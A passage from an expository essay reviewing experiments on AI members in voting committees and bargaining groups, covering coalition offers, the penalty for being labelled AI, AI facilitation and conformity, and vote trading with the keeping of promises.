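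The extended index rates 3 votes above 2 even though both small players have the same voting power. This is a flaw in a measure of power, but it may help predict people's behaviour, since they could easily feel that 3 votes deserve more than 2. Mash and colleagues tried each index in a statistical model of which offers people would accept, and the extended index did best by a small margin. Given one accepted and one rejected offer, the model rated the accepted one as more likely to succeed 71 per cent of the time with the extended index, 68 per cent with the Shapley-Shubik index and 65 per cent with the Banzhaf measure, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

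The software agent used this model to choose its offers. For each of about 45,000 possible divisions, it multiplied its own share by the estimated chance that all its partners would accept, then proposed the division with the highest result. For example, if it needs two partners and keeps 50 points, and each partner has a 0.8 chance of accepting, it can expect 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 points. If keeping 60 would lower each chance to 0.7, it can expect only 29.4 points, so keeping 50 is better.

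As proposer, the agent earned 43.78 points on average, compared with 27.26 for people playing with other people. It asked for more, yet 79 per cent of its coalitions succeeded, compared with 70 per cent of theirs. Individual responders accepted 86 per cent of the agent's offers and 85 per cent of people's.

People invited partners they did not need in 23 per cent of their coalitions. This lost them points, because each extra partner wants a share and can refuse. People also often misjudged who was strong. In one game, where the players had 6, 2, 2, 2 and 1 votes, the player with 1 vote offered 15 points to the player with 6 votes but 20 each to two of the players with 2 votes. About 41 per cent of people's offers did not match the responders' relative strength, and most of those offers failed.

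Some people asked for too little. In games where the five players had 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 votes, the agent, holding 4 votes, proposed to keep 50 points and give 25 to each of two players with 3 votes, who always accepted. People who proposed the same coalition kept only 35 points on average.

When someone else proposed, the agent accepted any share of at least 5 points. It averaged 34.7 points from the coalitions it joined, compared with 27.9 for people. About 35 per cent of the people rejected offers of 20 points or less. Players got new partners after every successful deal, so those who refused poor offers had less chance to build a reputation that might bring better offers later.

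Mash and colleagues report that the agent's lead is statistically significant, but it made only 32 proposals, too few to show how well it would do with different distributions of votes. *Human-computer Coalition Formation in Weighted Voting Games* (Mash, Fairstein and colleagues, 2020), a later journal article, adds an equilibrium analysis of the game and reports that an agent using such a model outperformed people.

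Mash and colleagues do not report whether the players knew that one of them might be a computer. They limited the agent to multiples of five partly to keep it from standing out, since more than 95 per cent of the shares that people proposed were multiples of five. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to well-chosen offers than of how they respond to an AI member.

### Voting again and again in a committee

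A simpler program can also beat people at voting. In *Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees*, Bitan, Gal and colleagues recruited 335 people for committees of three that ranked education, defence, health and transport as budget priorities. Some committees had one or two computer members. Members made no offers but voted at the same time in each of five rounds, and everyone could see everyone's preferences and past votes. A member scored one point for each pair of priorities that the committee ranked in the order the member preferred, up to six points.

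A member can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. In one version, the preferences were:

- Player 1: education, defence, health, transport
- Player 2: education, transport, defence, health
- Player 3: health, transport, defence, education

If everyone votes honestly, education beats each of the others by two votes to one. Defence beats health, health beats transport, and transport beats defence, forming a cycle. The rule breaks the cycle by reversing as few of these results as possible. The game's final ranking is education, health, transport, defence, and Player 1 scores 4. If Player 1 falsely puts defence first, the ranking becomes defence, education, health, transport, and Player 1 scores 5.

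One computer member always voted honestly. Another chose the ranking that would give it the highest score if its colleagues repeated their last votes. The table shows average scores in this version when the other two members were people.

| Who held the seat | As Player 1 | As Player 2 | As Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.56 | 3.69 | 1.28 |
| The program that used the last round's votes | 4.87 | 4.04 | 2.78 |
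| The honest program | 4.33 | 4.18 | 2.82 |

People voted less honestly in later rounds, but their scores did not improve significantly. They had a tool that calculated the result of any votes they wanted to try, yet in the weakest seat they scored less than half as much as the honest program. Their votes were also erratic, with 64 combinations appearing only once in 80 rounds played by three people. The program's assumption that people would repeat themselves was therefore usually wrong, but acting on it still helped in the great majority of cases.

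An AI member could vote this way without a language model, but it would need a record of how its colleagues voted, and they would have to disagree in ways it could exploit. A nearly unanimous board like Samruk-Kazyna's would give it few disagreements to exploit. The evidence is also limited to 13 to 17 games for each type of committee, and Bitan and colleagues do not report whether people knew which members were computers.

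### The penalty for being labelled AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied the effect of being labeled "AI" by itself. They put 2,234 people in the United States into groups of three and told them that some players might be AI, although people made every move. Each player saw whether the other two were labeled "Human" or "AI", but did not know their own label.

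The groups divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, keeping the same members and labels throughout. Players bargained by moving around a grid in which each cell was a different division. To reach an agreement, at least two players had to stay on the same cell for ten seconds, and anyone outside the agreement got nothing. The value of each point fell steadily from about 25 pence at the start of a round to nothing after two minutes. The researchers paid each player for one round chosen at random.

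In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round on average, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. They were in the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for players labelled human. When they were in it, they received £0.873 on average, compared with £0.996.

The difference in terms accounts for most of the gap. If both kinds of player had joined agreements equally often, at the average of the two rates, the worse terms alone would have cost players labelled AI about £0.106 per round, or 71 per cent of the gap. Exclusion accounts for the other 29 per cent. A body that checked only how often its AI member joined the winning side might therefore miss most of that member's disadvantage. By contrast, an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, which Godazgar and colleagues cite, found that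 women earned less than men mainly because coalitions left them out.

The researchers had registered five predictions before collecting the data. The results support two of them, and partly support a third.

| Prediction | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Players labelled AI earn less | £0.150 less per round in the main model | Yes |
| Players reach more two-player deals with partners labelled human | 62.9% of such deals for players labelled human, 52.8% for players labelled AI | Partly |
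| First offers give less to players labelled AI | About 0.73 points less | Yes |
| Players keep more for themselves in deals with partners labelled AI | About 0.18 points more, which could be chance | No |
| The penalty is smaller when the AI acts for a person | £0.148 per round, compared with £0.160 for an independent AI | No |

The second prediction held only for players labelled human. The figure for players labelled AI was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The fourth prediction narrowly failed. Under the one-sided test originally planned, the extra points would have been significant, though not the extra money. For the fifth prediction, describing the AI as a person's delegate had no clear benefit, but the data do not rule out a small one.

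More than half of the agreements included all three players, although the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts that a proposer will give points to only one partner. Terms can therefore explain most of the gap even though players did not clearly keep more in two-player deals with partners labelled AI. Once two players have settled on a cell, the third must usually accept whatever it offers them or get nothing. The last player to join received 2.6 points less than the first. Players labelled AI were no more likely to join last, but they still received about half a point less than other players who joined at the same stage. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

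The penalty was larger when most of the group was labelled human. The player labelled AI earned a quarter less than the others when both of them were labelled human, but the difference was about 13 per cent in groups with two players labelled AI and one labelled human. Existing boards typically have a single AI member sitting with several people, so the penalty would be largest there if the pattern carries over to larger groups.

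Proposers may have offered less because they expected an AI to accept less, or because they thought it deserved less. The first explanation is plausible, since the agent that Mash and colleagues built would have accepted 5 points out of 100. But the players labelled AI were people, who presumably refused poor offers about as often as anyone else. If the low offers came from a mistaken expectation, proposers should have corrected it with experience, but the gap in earnings did not clearly change over ten rounds. The difference in first offers grew among proposers labelled human. Players who kept receiving low offers without knowing why may also have gradually learned to accept them.

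An AI member that knows its colleagues can tell it is an AI could respond differently. Its principal might instruct it to refuse anything below an equal share. Under majority rule, though, the other members could then leave it out of the coalition instead of offering it worse terms.

About 9 per cent of players in the experiment said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were real, so the measured penalty may be too small. Many people dropped out, and the researchers do not report whether dropout rates differed between the two labels. Real AI systems might also earn better treatment through their behaviour. Godazgar and colleagues cite other research in which the differences shrank when the AI acted fairly or when groups shared cooperative norms.

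### Advisers, coaches and delegates

The AI delegate in Godazgar's experiment existed only as a description. In two studies by overlapping research teams, real AI systems played a three-player bargaining game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Chips of other colours are worth between 10 cents and a dollar, depending on the player, and each player knows only their own values. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents, trading the first player's blue chip for the second's green one leaves the first 30 cents better off and the second 40 cents.

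The three players take turns proposing a trade, for nine turns in all, and the other two accept or reject it. If both accept, the game picks one of them at random to make the trade. A trade doesn't need a majority, so the game tests how well players bargain but does not involve forming a winning coalition.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people played the game in groups of three, and groups of AI players then played the same games. In the version with three colours, the people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible total gain, and groups of GPT-4o players achieved 62 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Programs written for this game did best, achieving up to 80 per cent, although the other players often rejected their self-interested offers. These programs started with every possible set of values the other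 players could have, then ruled out those that did not fit the other players' responses.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to propose trades that looked fair, but others rejected many of them. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave the other players a large part of the gain, and they usually accepted. Qian and colleagues never had people and GPT-4o play together, and the similar totals are not enough to predict what would happen if they did. The person might take advantage of GPT-4o's generous offers, or both might gain from faster agreement. Both language models in the study date from May 2024.

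*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) combined people and AI in a bargaining game. 243 people in 81 groups of three played the game three times, each time with access to a different kind of AI help. Players chose on each turn whether to use it. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

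Qian and colleagues had found that this model could not reliably propose valid trades. Zhu and colleagues gave it more detailed instructions and forced its answers into a fixed format, and it then failed on only 7 of 2,519 requests. In simulations, groups made up only of these agents achieved 59.5 per cent of the largest possible gain, compared with 53.7 per cent for the all-human groups in the earlier study. How a principal sets up a model may therefore matter as much as which model it chooses.

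| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Share of proposals made with its help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Group gain above the all-human groups, in percentage points | 0.6 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Average joint gain from accepted trades, proposed with AI help | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Average joint gain from accepted trades, proposed without it | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

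The remaining 21 per cent of players would have chosen no AI help. Those who preferred the adviser often mentioned control. One wrote that the adviser helped with difficult strategies while leaving them in charge.

The delegate had the largest effect on group gains, but the evidence for it is weak. The gain of 8.4 points would have been statistically significant if it had been the only comparison, but it was not significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help. The comparison group also came from an earlier experiment, so the players may have differed in other ways.

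Zhu and colleagues argue that delegates did better because people could not interfere with the AI's proposals. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. After hearing from the coach, players kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96 per cent of the time. In this game at least, people with the same assistant did not simply vote as it suggested.

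The trades fit this explanation less well. Proposals made with the adviser's help led to 158 trades, nearly as valuable as the 160 that came from the delegate's proposals. Multiplying the number of trades by their average value shows that almost nine-tenths of the difference in total gains between delegate and adviser games came from proposals that people made without AI help. Those proposals led to more trades in delegate games, and the trades were worth more.

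People may have learned from the delegates' offers, or the players who refused to hand over control may have been better bargainers, so that the proposals made without help came from a stronger group. The model's delay may also have mattered. It took more than ten seconds of a 60-second turn to answer, which left players less time to think about the adviser's suggestion or act on the coach's comments.

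The delegates' effect on other players is hard to determine for the same reason. In delegate games, people who made all their own proposals earned 21.8 per cent of the group's largest possible gain, compared with 17.9 per cent for a player in an all-human group and 20.1 per cent for people who used the delegate. If the delegates caused this, they helped the other players instead of exploiting them. But the increase over all-human groups was not significant after correction, and people had chosen whether to use the delegate. Zhu and colleagues suggest assigning delegates at random to separate the delegate's effect from the effect of the kind of person who refuses one.

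Players could not see whether others were using AI, so knowing this could not affect their behavior, and the gains may not last once people do know. If other players offered less to anyone with a delegate, as they did in Godazgar's experiment, the person using it could lose some or all of the gains from better proposals. A member of a mixed body might then prefer to take an adviser's suggestions privately and present them as their own.

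### What the choice of model and instructions changes

A body that appoints an AI member has to choose a model and write its instructions. For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between pairs of AI systems, with no people involved. In each, a buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The main comparison used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, grouped into three levels of capability.

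The more capable models made fewer costly mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that would lose money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. An AI member running on a weak model might therefore need a separate check on any deal before its vote counted.

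Capability was a poorer predictor of who got the larger share. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers received on average 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model was strong by other measures, but it kept only 27 per cent of the gain when selling to the other companies' best models. Replacing one supplier's model with another's could change how an AI member bargains even if its instructions stayed the same.

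The instructions mattered more. Both sides' prompts included how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. These stated levels of patience explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the main experiment was designed to produce. A round between two AI systems takes seconds, so the patience stated in an agent's instructions need not match what its principal actually loses from delay. Liang and Xu conclude that a principal can choose the stated level of patience to get a better deal.

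This advice may not carry over to a committee. In these negotiations, both sides could see both numbers, whereas human colleagues might not believe an AI member that claimed to be in no hurry. The negotiations also had only two parties, so a patient agent did not risk being left out of the deal, as it would under majority rule.

When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, without written messages, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. A member's performance in numbers-only trials may therefore poorly predict how it will bargain in a meeting, where members also talk.

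### The combination that nobody has tested

Each of these experiments had only some of the following features: a capable AI member with its own vote, repeated bargaining, people who knew they were bargaining with an AI, and decisions with consequences outside the game.

| Experiment | Did people face a real AI system? | Did they know? | Could the AI vote or accept offers? | Same partners again? |
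|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mash and colleagues (2017) | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Not after a successful deal |
| Bitan and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes, for five rounds |
| Godazgar and colleagues | No | They were told so falsely | No AI took part | Yes, for ten rounds |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, through other players' helpers | No, the game hid it | Only for a player who delegated | Yes, for three games |
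| Qian and colleagues | No | Does not apply | Yes, but only with other AI players | Within one game |
| Liang and Xu | No | Does not apply | Yes, but only with other AI systems | Within one negotiation |

Subtracting the 18 per cent penalty from the advantage that Mash and colleagues measured would not give a reliable forecast for an AI member whose colleagues know it is an AI. The games had different rules, and the effect of an agent's skill may depend on whether people know it is an AI. The agent's predictions also came from data on how people respond to other people. If people would reject an offer from a machine that they would accept from a person, the agent would overestimate its chances until it had new data.

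Small payments are another reason for caution. Nobody in Godazgar's experiment could win more than £3.06 from bargaining. A director who votes on a real acquisition has a reputation and perhaps a job to protect, and may have to explain a deal with the AI member to shareholders. Those stakes could make directors more suspicious of the AI's offers, or more willing to accept a good one from any member.

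Repeated meetings could also remove an advantage the software had in these games. The agent that accepted any offer of at least 5 points did well partly because its partners never had time to notice this rule. Colleagues who bargained with it every month could work out its minimum and offer exactly that.

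## How an AI member affects discussion before the vote

An AI member can change a decision even when its own vote makes no difference, because other members may vote differently after hearing it. Suppose four people and an AI member are deciding whether to close a branch office, and closing it takes three votes. Alice is in favour, Bob is against, and Carol and Dan are undecided but would vote no unless persuaded. The AI speaks first, argues for closure and persuades them both. The motion now has three human votes, so it passes however the AI votes. If the AI had voted yes without speaking, the motion would have failed with two votes. Its vote isn't pivotal in either case. The AI could have achieved the same result as a non-voting observer, since a majority of four people is also three.

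Persuasion is rarely certain. Suppose Carol and Dan each have a 20 per cent chance of voting yes, independently. Without the AI's support, the motion needs both of them and passes 4 per cent of the time. If the AI silently votes yes, the motion needs only one of them and passes 36 per cent of the time. If the AI has no vote but makes a statement that raises each person's chance to 70 per cent, the motion passes 49 per cent of the time. The statement helps the motion more than a silent vote would whenever it raises each person's chance above 60 per cent.

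The AI might persuade Carol to support closing the office by telling her something she didn't know, such as when the lease ends. It might also make closure look like the majority view, or speak so early that the discussion never reaches the alternatives. Carol is learning if her change of mind depends on how good the AI's reasons are, and conforming if it depends on the speaker being an AI or on how many AIs agree. Dan may already have wanted to close the office, in which case the AI only gave him an excuse to vote for it.

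### Following reasons or following numbers

The clearest evidence on conformity comes from people deciding alone. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make 50 predictions each. Depending on the task, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. After each prediction, they read advice with reasons from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. Their initial predictions were right 64 per cent of the time, and each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time.

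The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from that of the majority on a panel of three advisers. The last column is calculated from how often people kept a right answer.

| Task | Panel | Switched from a wrong answer to the panel's right one | Gave up a right answer for the panel's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Two to one | 46% | 40% |
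| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two to one | 37% | 35% |

People switched at most slightly more often when the advisers were right than when they were wrong. The difference would have been much larger if people had mainly been weighing the reasons. When a unanimous panel advised them on reoffending or dating, they gave up right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. They switched roughly twice as often when the panel was unanimous, which looks like conformity to the number of advisers who agreed. But the cases that misled all three advisers were probably deceptive, with plausible reasons for the wrong answer, so some of the people who switched may have been trying to learn.

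Few participants felt pressured by the AI, and their average rating of that pressure was between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Following the panel did not make them less accurate overall. Three advisers improved accuracy more than one did on the income and dating tasks, but the difference was not significant on the reoffending task. Five advisers improved accuracy no more than three. In panels of five, a single dissenting adviser made participants less likely to change their answers on the reoffending and dating tasks. When the five split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy.

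Agreement among advisers adds evidence only if they form their opinions independently. Copies of an AI that always agree, like the AI bloc on the board of nine, amount to a single opinion. A director who hears three such members support a motion may therefore give their agreement far more weight than it deserves.

### Getting members to share what they know

AI systems can also help people learn from each other. Groups tend to discuss facts everyone already knows and overlook those only one member knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can identify the best option only by combining its members' private information.

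Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three people choose among three job candidates. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, two of which nobody else had. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the text chat and stepped in when it judged this would help. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, or argued for another candidate if the group was agreeing too quickly. It wasn't given the ratings or the right answer. With its help, 56.5 per cent of groups chose the best candidate unanimously, compared with 32.6 per cent without it.

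The result was the same whether the AI addressed the whole group or messaged each person privately. When it addressed the whole group, members shared more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 versus 1.7 without the AI. Private messages had no clear effect on this number, so fact-sharing can't fully explain the improvement. Groups with the AI were also more likely to vote unanimously, whether or not their choice was right. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members agreed, some of the improvement may reflect easier agreement rather than better judgement.

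An earlier and larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), had a less encouraging result. In it, 281 groups of five people chose a city to host a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds to draw people out and keep track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, but 23 per cent of them chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the groups without help. That difference could be due to chance. Groups with a human facilitator did no better than those without one.

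The groups had trouble using the facts they had shared. If each group with the AI had added up the good and bad points mentioned in its discussion, 63 per cent would have chosen the best city. About 90 per cent of all the groups were unanimous, but only about a quarter chose the best city.

The results probably differ partly because everyone's information in the city task favoured the same wrong city, whereas in the hiring task each person's information favoured a different candidate. One of the three therefore began with the right candidate, and the group had a disagreement to discuss. The AI in the hiring task also challenged early agreement, which the AI in the city task was not instructed to do. The models and group sizes differed too, so the two experiments can't show which difference mattered.

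In both experiments, the AI had no facts that the members lacked. An AI member such as SKAI might contribute such facts from its archive of board papers. Researchers could test whether people learn from these facts by giving an AI one relevant fact and varying how strongly that fact bears on the decision. If members gave weak and strong facts the same weight, they would be following the AI rather than learning from the facts.

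### An AI that argues against the group

A dissenting AI can improve people's answers while making the discussion less pleasant. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three, some of which secretly included one or two AI members. The AI members were either supportive or contrarian. The groups had ten minutes to discuss an ethical dilemma, a piece of creative writing, or which items would best help them survive after crash-landing in the cold. Each person did the task alone before and after the discussion, so there was no group vote.

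In groups of two people and an AI, a contrarian AI lowered people's sense that it was safe to speak up by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. It also lowered the rated quality of the discussion by 0.86 standard deviations, while a supportive AI raised it by 0.59. But on a survival task, people who worked with the contrarian AI improved their own rankings by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups did. A board that judges a dissenting AI by how well meetings seem to go might therefore remove a useful member.

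Disagreement may not have caused that improvement. In a follow-up comparison, people who discussed the survival task with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, so the models may have known more about surviving in the cold. People did not clearly improve on the other two tasks. They correctly identified only 31 per cent of their AI teammates and mistook 28 per cent of the human ones for AI, so most can't have been deferring to a teammate because it was an AI.

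Dissent seems easier to dismiss when everyone knows it comes from an AI. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" to choose a team leader and a contractor. The instructions led the seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior to prefer a more ambitious one. In one version, an AI raised a counterargument after every eight messages. Juniors were more satisfied with these discussions than with those without the AI, but the final decisions largely stayed the same. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups should have changed their minds.

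In another version, the junior could also send objections to the AI privately, and the AI presented them as its own. This was supposed to protect juniors, but they felt less safe and less influential than they did without the AI. One senior explained: "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This senior discounted the argument because of who made it, which is the opposite of conformity but no closer to learning. If a human director asks an AI member to raise an unpopular point, the point may carry less weight than if the director had raised it.

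### Speaking first and sounding like the majority

Most of the evidence on speaking order comes from AI-only meetings, and it is mixed. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied debates between one strong AI agent and two weaker ones. When the strong agent spoke first rather than last, its influence on the final majority answer was 21 percentage points greater and the group was more accurate. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), however, three AI agents planned trips together, and when their preferences conflicted, proposals from the second and third speakers, who already knew what the others wanted, were more likely to succeed.

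Speaking first may help more when members are looking for a correct answer, and speaking later may help when they need a compromise. If the same is true of people, an AI member should give its estimate of a factory's cost early but wait to suggest how to divide the budget.

Even a polite AI member can make one side look stronger than it is. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) describes discussions between two people and an AI agent that tried to persuade them through subtle agreement and negotiation. The agent's agreement made whichever opinion was already dominant seem stronger, and people without firm preferences had to work harder to avoid feeling outnumbered. Pairs who talked without the agent first could express their own ideas before deciding how to use its suggestions.

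The share of AI members may also affect whose ideas the group adopts. In a game reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents repeatedly described the same abstract shape to random partners. The final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike than in all-human groups when one participant in eight was an AI, but 23 per cent less alike when a third were. When three-quarters were AI, agreement recovered, but groups adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, listing triangles and squares rather than calling it a sitting rabbit, as people did.

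In one game, people at first resisted copying partners they believed were AI, but they gave way as the agents' wording came to look like the group's norm. They conformed to what most of the group seemed to be doing, and nobody had to give a reason. The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, which helped them pull the group towards their wording. Because the game had no vote and nothing at stake, it is better evidence about how a group chooses its words than about how it makes decisions. Only three agents took part in the condition closest to a board with one AI member.

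### An excuse for a choice already made

An AI's advice can be useful to a member who doesn't believe it. Suppose Dan expects the staff to blame him for closing the office. If he can say that he followed the AI's analysis, he can expect less blame for voting yes. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) supports part of this. Participants could give up some of their own pay to punish someone who had behaved selfishly, and they punished less if that person had received selfish advice. The reduction was the same whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

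That experiment tested how others judge the person who takes the advice, not whether people seek advice to escape blame. A court may also be less forgiving than the participants, since relying on an AI system may not protect a director from liability. To find out whether members use the AI's advice as an excuse, a researcher could ask for their private opinions before and after the AI speaks and compare these with their votes. If Dan's vote changes but his private opinion does not, he has used the advice as an excuse.

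### Does AI reduce groupthink or spread it?

Groupthink occurs when members' wish to agree stops them from examining a decision properly. Stafford, who runs the board-software company Diligent, told Birchall that an AI devil's advocate can spare directors "awkward" arguments. One chief executive uses AI this way by having it play an activist investor. Freebairn, the board recruiter, warns that AI could cause groupthink in a new way if directors rely too heavily on a tool few of them understand.

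The hiring experiment is the best evidence for Stafford's side. Its members started with different views, and an AI with no favourite candidate challenged them before they had settled on an answer. His argument is weaker where senior members can ignore the AI, as in the groups Lee and colleagues studied. Sparing directors an awkward argument may even be a disadvantage if they take an objection seriously only when a colleague is willing to defend it.

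Freebairn's warning fits the experiments in which several AIs agreed or AI agents made up most of the group. Directors who all consult the same assistant before a meeting may also arrive with the same mistaken preference, much like the groups in the city task. An AI facilitator didn't help those groups choose better, and a board's AI facilitator might run on the same model that misled the directors.

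A board could reduce this risk by having directors write down their views before consulting the AI. Córdova and colleagues had participants in groups with and without AI choose a candidate before their discussion. Written views would also let the board see how many directors changed their minds after hearing the AI, which it can't learn from the final vote count.

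## How votes are traded and whether promises are kept

When a director's vote differs from the view they wrote down beforehand, the discussion may have changed their mind, or they may have traded the vote for support on something else. Suppose a committee of three decides two bills by majority vote. Member 2 is an AI, and its gains and losses are those of whoever it represents.

| | If A passes | If B passes | If both pass |
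|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Member 2 (AI) | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Member 3 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Without a deal, bills A and B each have one supporter and two opponents, so both fail and no one gains or loses. If member 1 votes for B in return for the AI member's vote for A, both pass. The two traders gain 3 each and member 3 loses 4, for a net group gain of 2.

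Suppose member 3 would lose 7 from each bill instead of 2. The traders still gain 3 each, so they have the same reason to make the deal. But member 3 loses 14, and the group has a net loss of 8.

### Does vote exchange help the group?

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for vote exchange in 1962. An ordinary vote gives equal weight to a member who would gain 5 and one who would lose 2. By trading, members can give up votes on matters they care little about and win on those they care about most. In the first version of the example, trading leads the committee to pass two worthwhile bills it would otherwise have rejected.

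Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, replied that a trade helps the traders but may harm everyone else. They thought that occasional trading was probably good for a group, but that when everybody trades, everybody can end up worse off. This can happen when each of the three possible pairs of members has two bills of its own, with the same payoffs as before. Each member gains 3 from each of two trades and is the outsider in the third. Every member finishes with a gain of 2 if outsiders lose 2 from each bill, but with a loss of 8 if outsiders lose 7. A pair that refused to trade would do even worse, because each of its members would give up a gain of 3 and still lose as the outsider in another pair's trade.

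Vote trading therefore helps this committee only if outsiders lose less than 3 per bill. Requiring unanimity would let member 3 veto both bills in the original example, but *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Uslaner and Davis, 1975) finds that the paradox can occur under unanimity too.

An AI member could make this problem worse just by being good at finding deals. People may overlook many possible trades across a long agenda, but software could search them all before a meeting. That might turn the occasional trading that Riker and Brams thought beneficial into the systematic trading they warned about.

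### Trading the votes themselves

Member 3 could break up the deal between the other two by offering to vote for A if member 1 votes against B. Only A would then pass, leaving member 1 with 5 instead of 3 and member 3 with −2 instead of −4. But the AI member and member 3 prefer passing neither bill to passing A alone, and member 1 and the AI member prefer passing both to passing neither. The bargaining could therefore cycle, because a majority always prefers some other outcome. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, argued that the same preferences that make vote trading possible also produce such cycles.

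The circle stops if members exchange the votes themselves instead of promises. After the trade, member 1 holds two votes on A and none on B, while the AI member holds two on B and none on A. Member 3's counter-offer now fails because member 1 has no vote on B to give. Palfrey and Casella prove in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* that such trading can always reach, in a finite number of steps, a stable allocation where no further trade can be agreed. The proof holds for any number of voters and bills, as long as what a member gains from one bill doesn't depend on whether another passes.

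If any group of members may trade, the outcome is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would help one member without hurting another. This guarantee is weak. Even the trade that lowers the group's total payoff by 8 is Pareto optimal, since cancelling it would leave each trader 3 worse off.

Casella and Palfrey also tested an earlier version of the theory in a laboratory experiment where people traded votes in pairs. Stability helped predict how the votes ended up, but the results only weakly supported the theory's account of how trading reaches that outcome. An AI member that relied on the theory might therefore have some idea of where the trading would end, but much less idea of what its colleagues would offer next.

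### When breaking a promise pays

Most committees don't let members hand over their votes, so a trader can only promise how it will vote. Suppose the committee votes on A first, the AI member keeps its promise, and A passes. If member 1 then votes against B, it finishes with 5 instead of 3, and the AI member's side loses 2. An AI member that predicted this would refuse the deal, so even a trade worth making wouldn't happen. Voting on both bills at once doesn't help, because each trader then gains 2 by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

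Reputation is the usual remedy for broken promises. When legislators vote by name, they can see whether a partner kept a bargain, and *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) argues that vote trading is likely to develop only among members who deal with each other repeatedly. If the same trade comes up at every meeting and anyone who breaks a promise never gets another deal, Member 1 should keep its promise as long as it values each meeting's deal at least 40 per cent as much as the previous meeting's.

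An AI member could build a long public record of kept promises, but the record is a poor guide to its next vote if its principal has changed the model or its instructions. The possibility of such a change also gives people less reason to keep their promises to the AI member. Suppose someone values the next meeting's deal at 90 per cent of today's, but sees a 60 per cent chance that the AI member will be replaced before then by a version that doesn't trade votes. The next deal is then worth only 36 per cent of today's to them, and they do better by breaking their promise. A principal could reduce this problem by giving each new version a record of past deals and an instruction to honour them.

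A package vote removes the need for a promise. If the committee votes on a single motion containing both bills, each trader gains 3 by supporting it and has no later vote on which to cheat. This works as well for an AI member as for a person. But whoever controls the agenda has to allow the package, both bills have to be ready at the same time, and the package does not help member 3.

With escrow, a third party holds something of value until both sides have kept their promises. Member 1 could give the secretary a signed ballot in favour of B, to count only if the AI member votes for A. Or it could put down a deposit worth more than 2, which it would lose if it broke the deal. If the AI member has to deliver later, a ballot in escrow also protects its colleagues from a change in its instructions, provided that nobody can withdraw the ballot. The AI member's principal would have to provide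 any deposit. Company boards may not be able to use either method, because directors are supposed to exercise their judgement at the time of the decision, and a court might object to a director who had given up that judgement in advance.

### Programs that read each other

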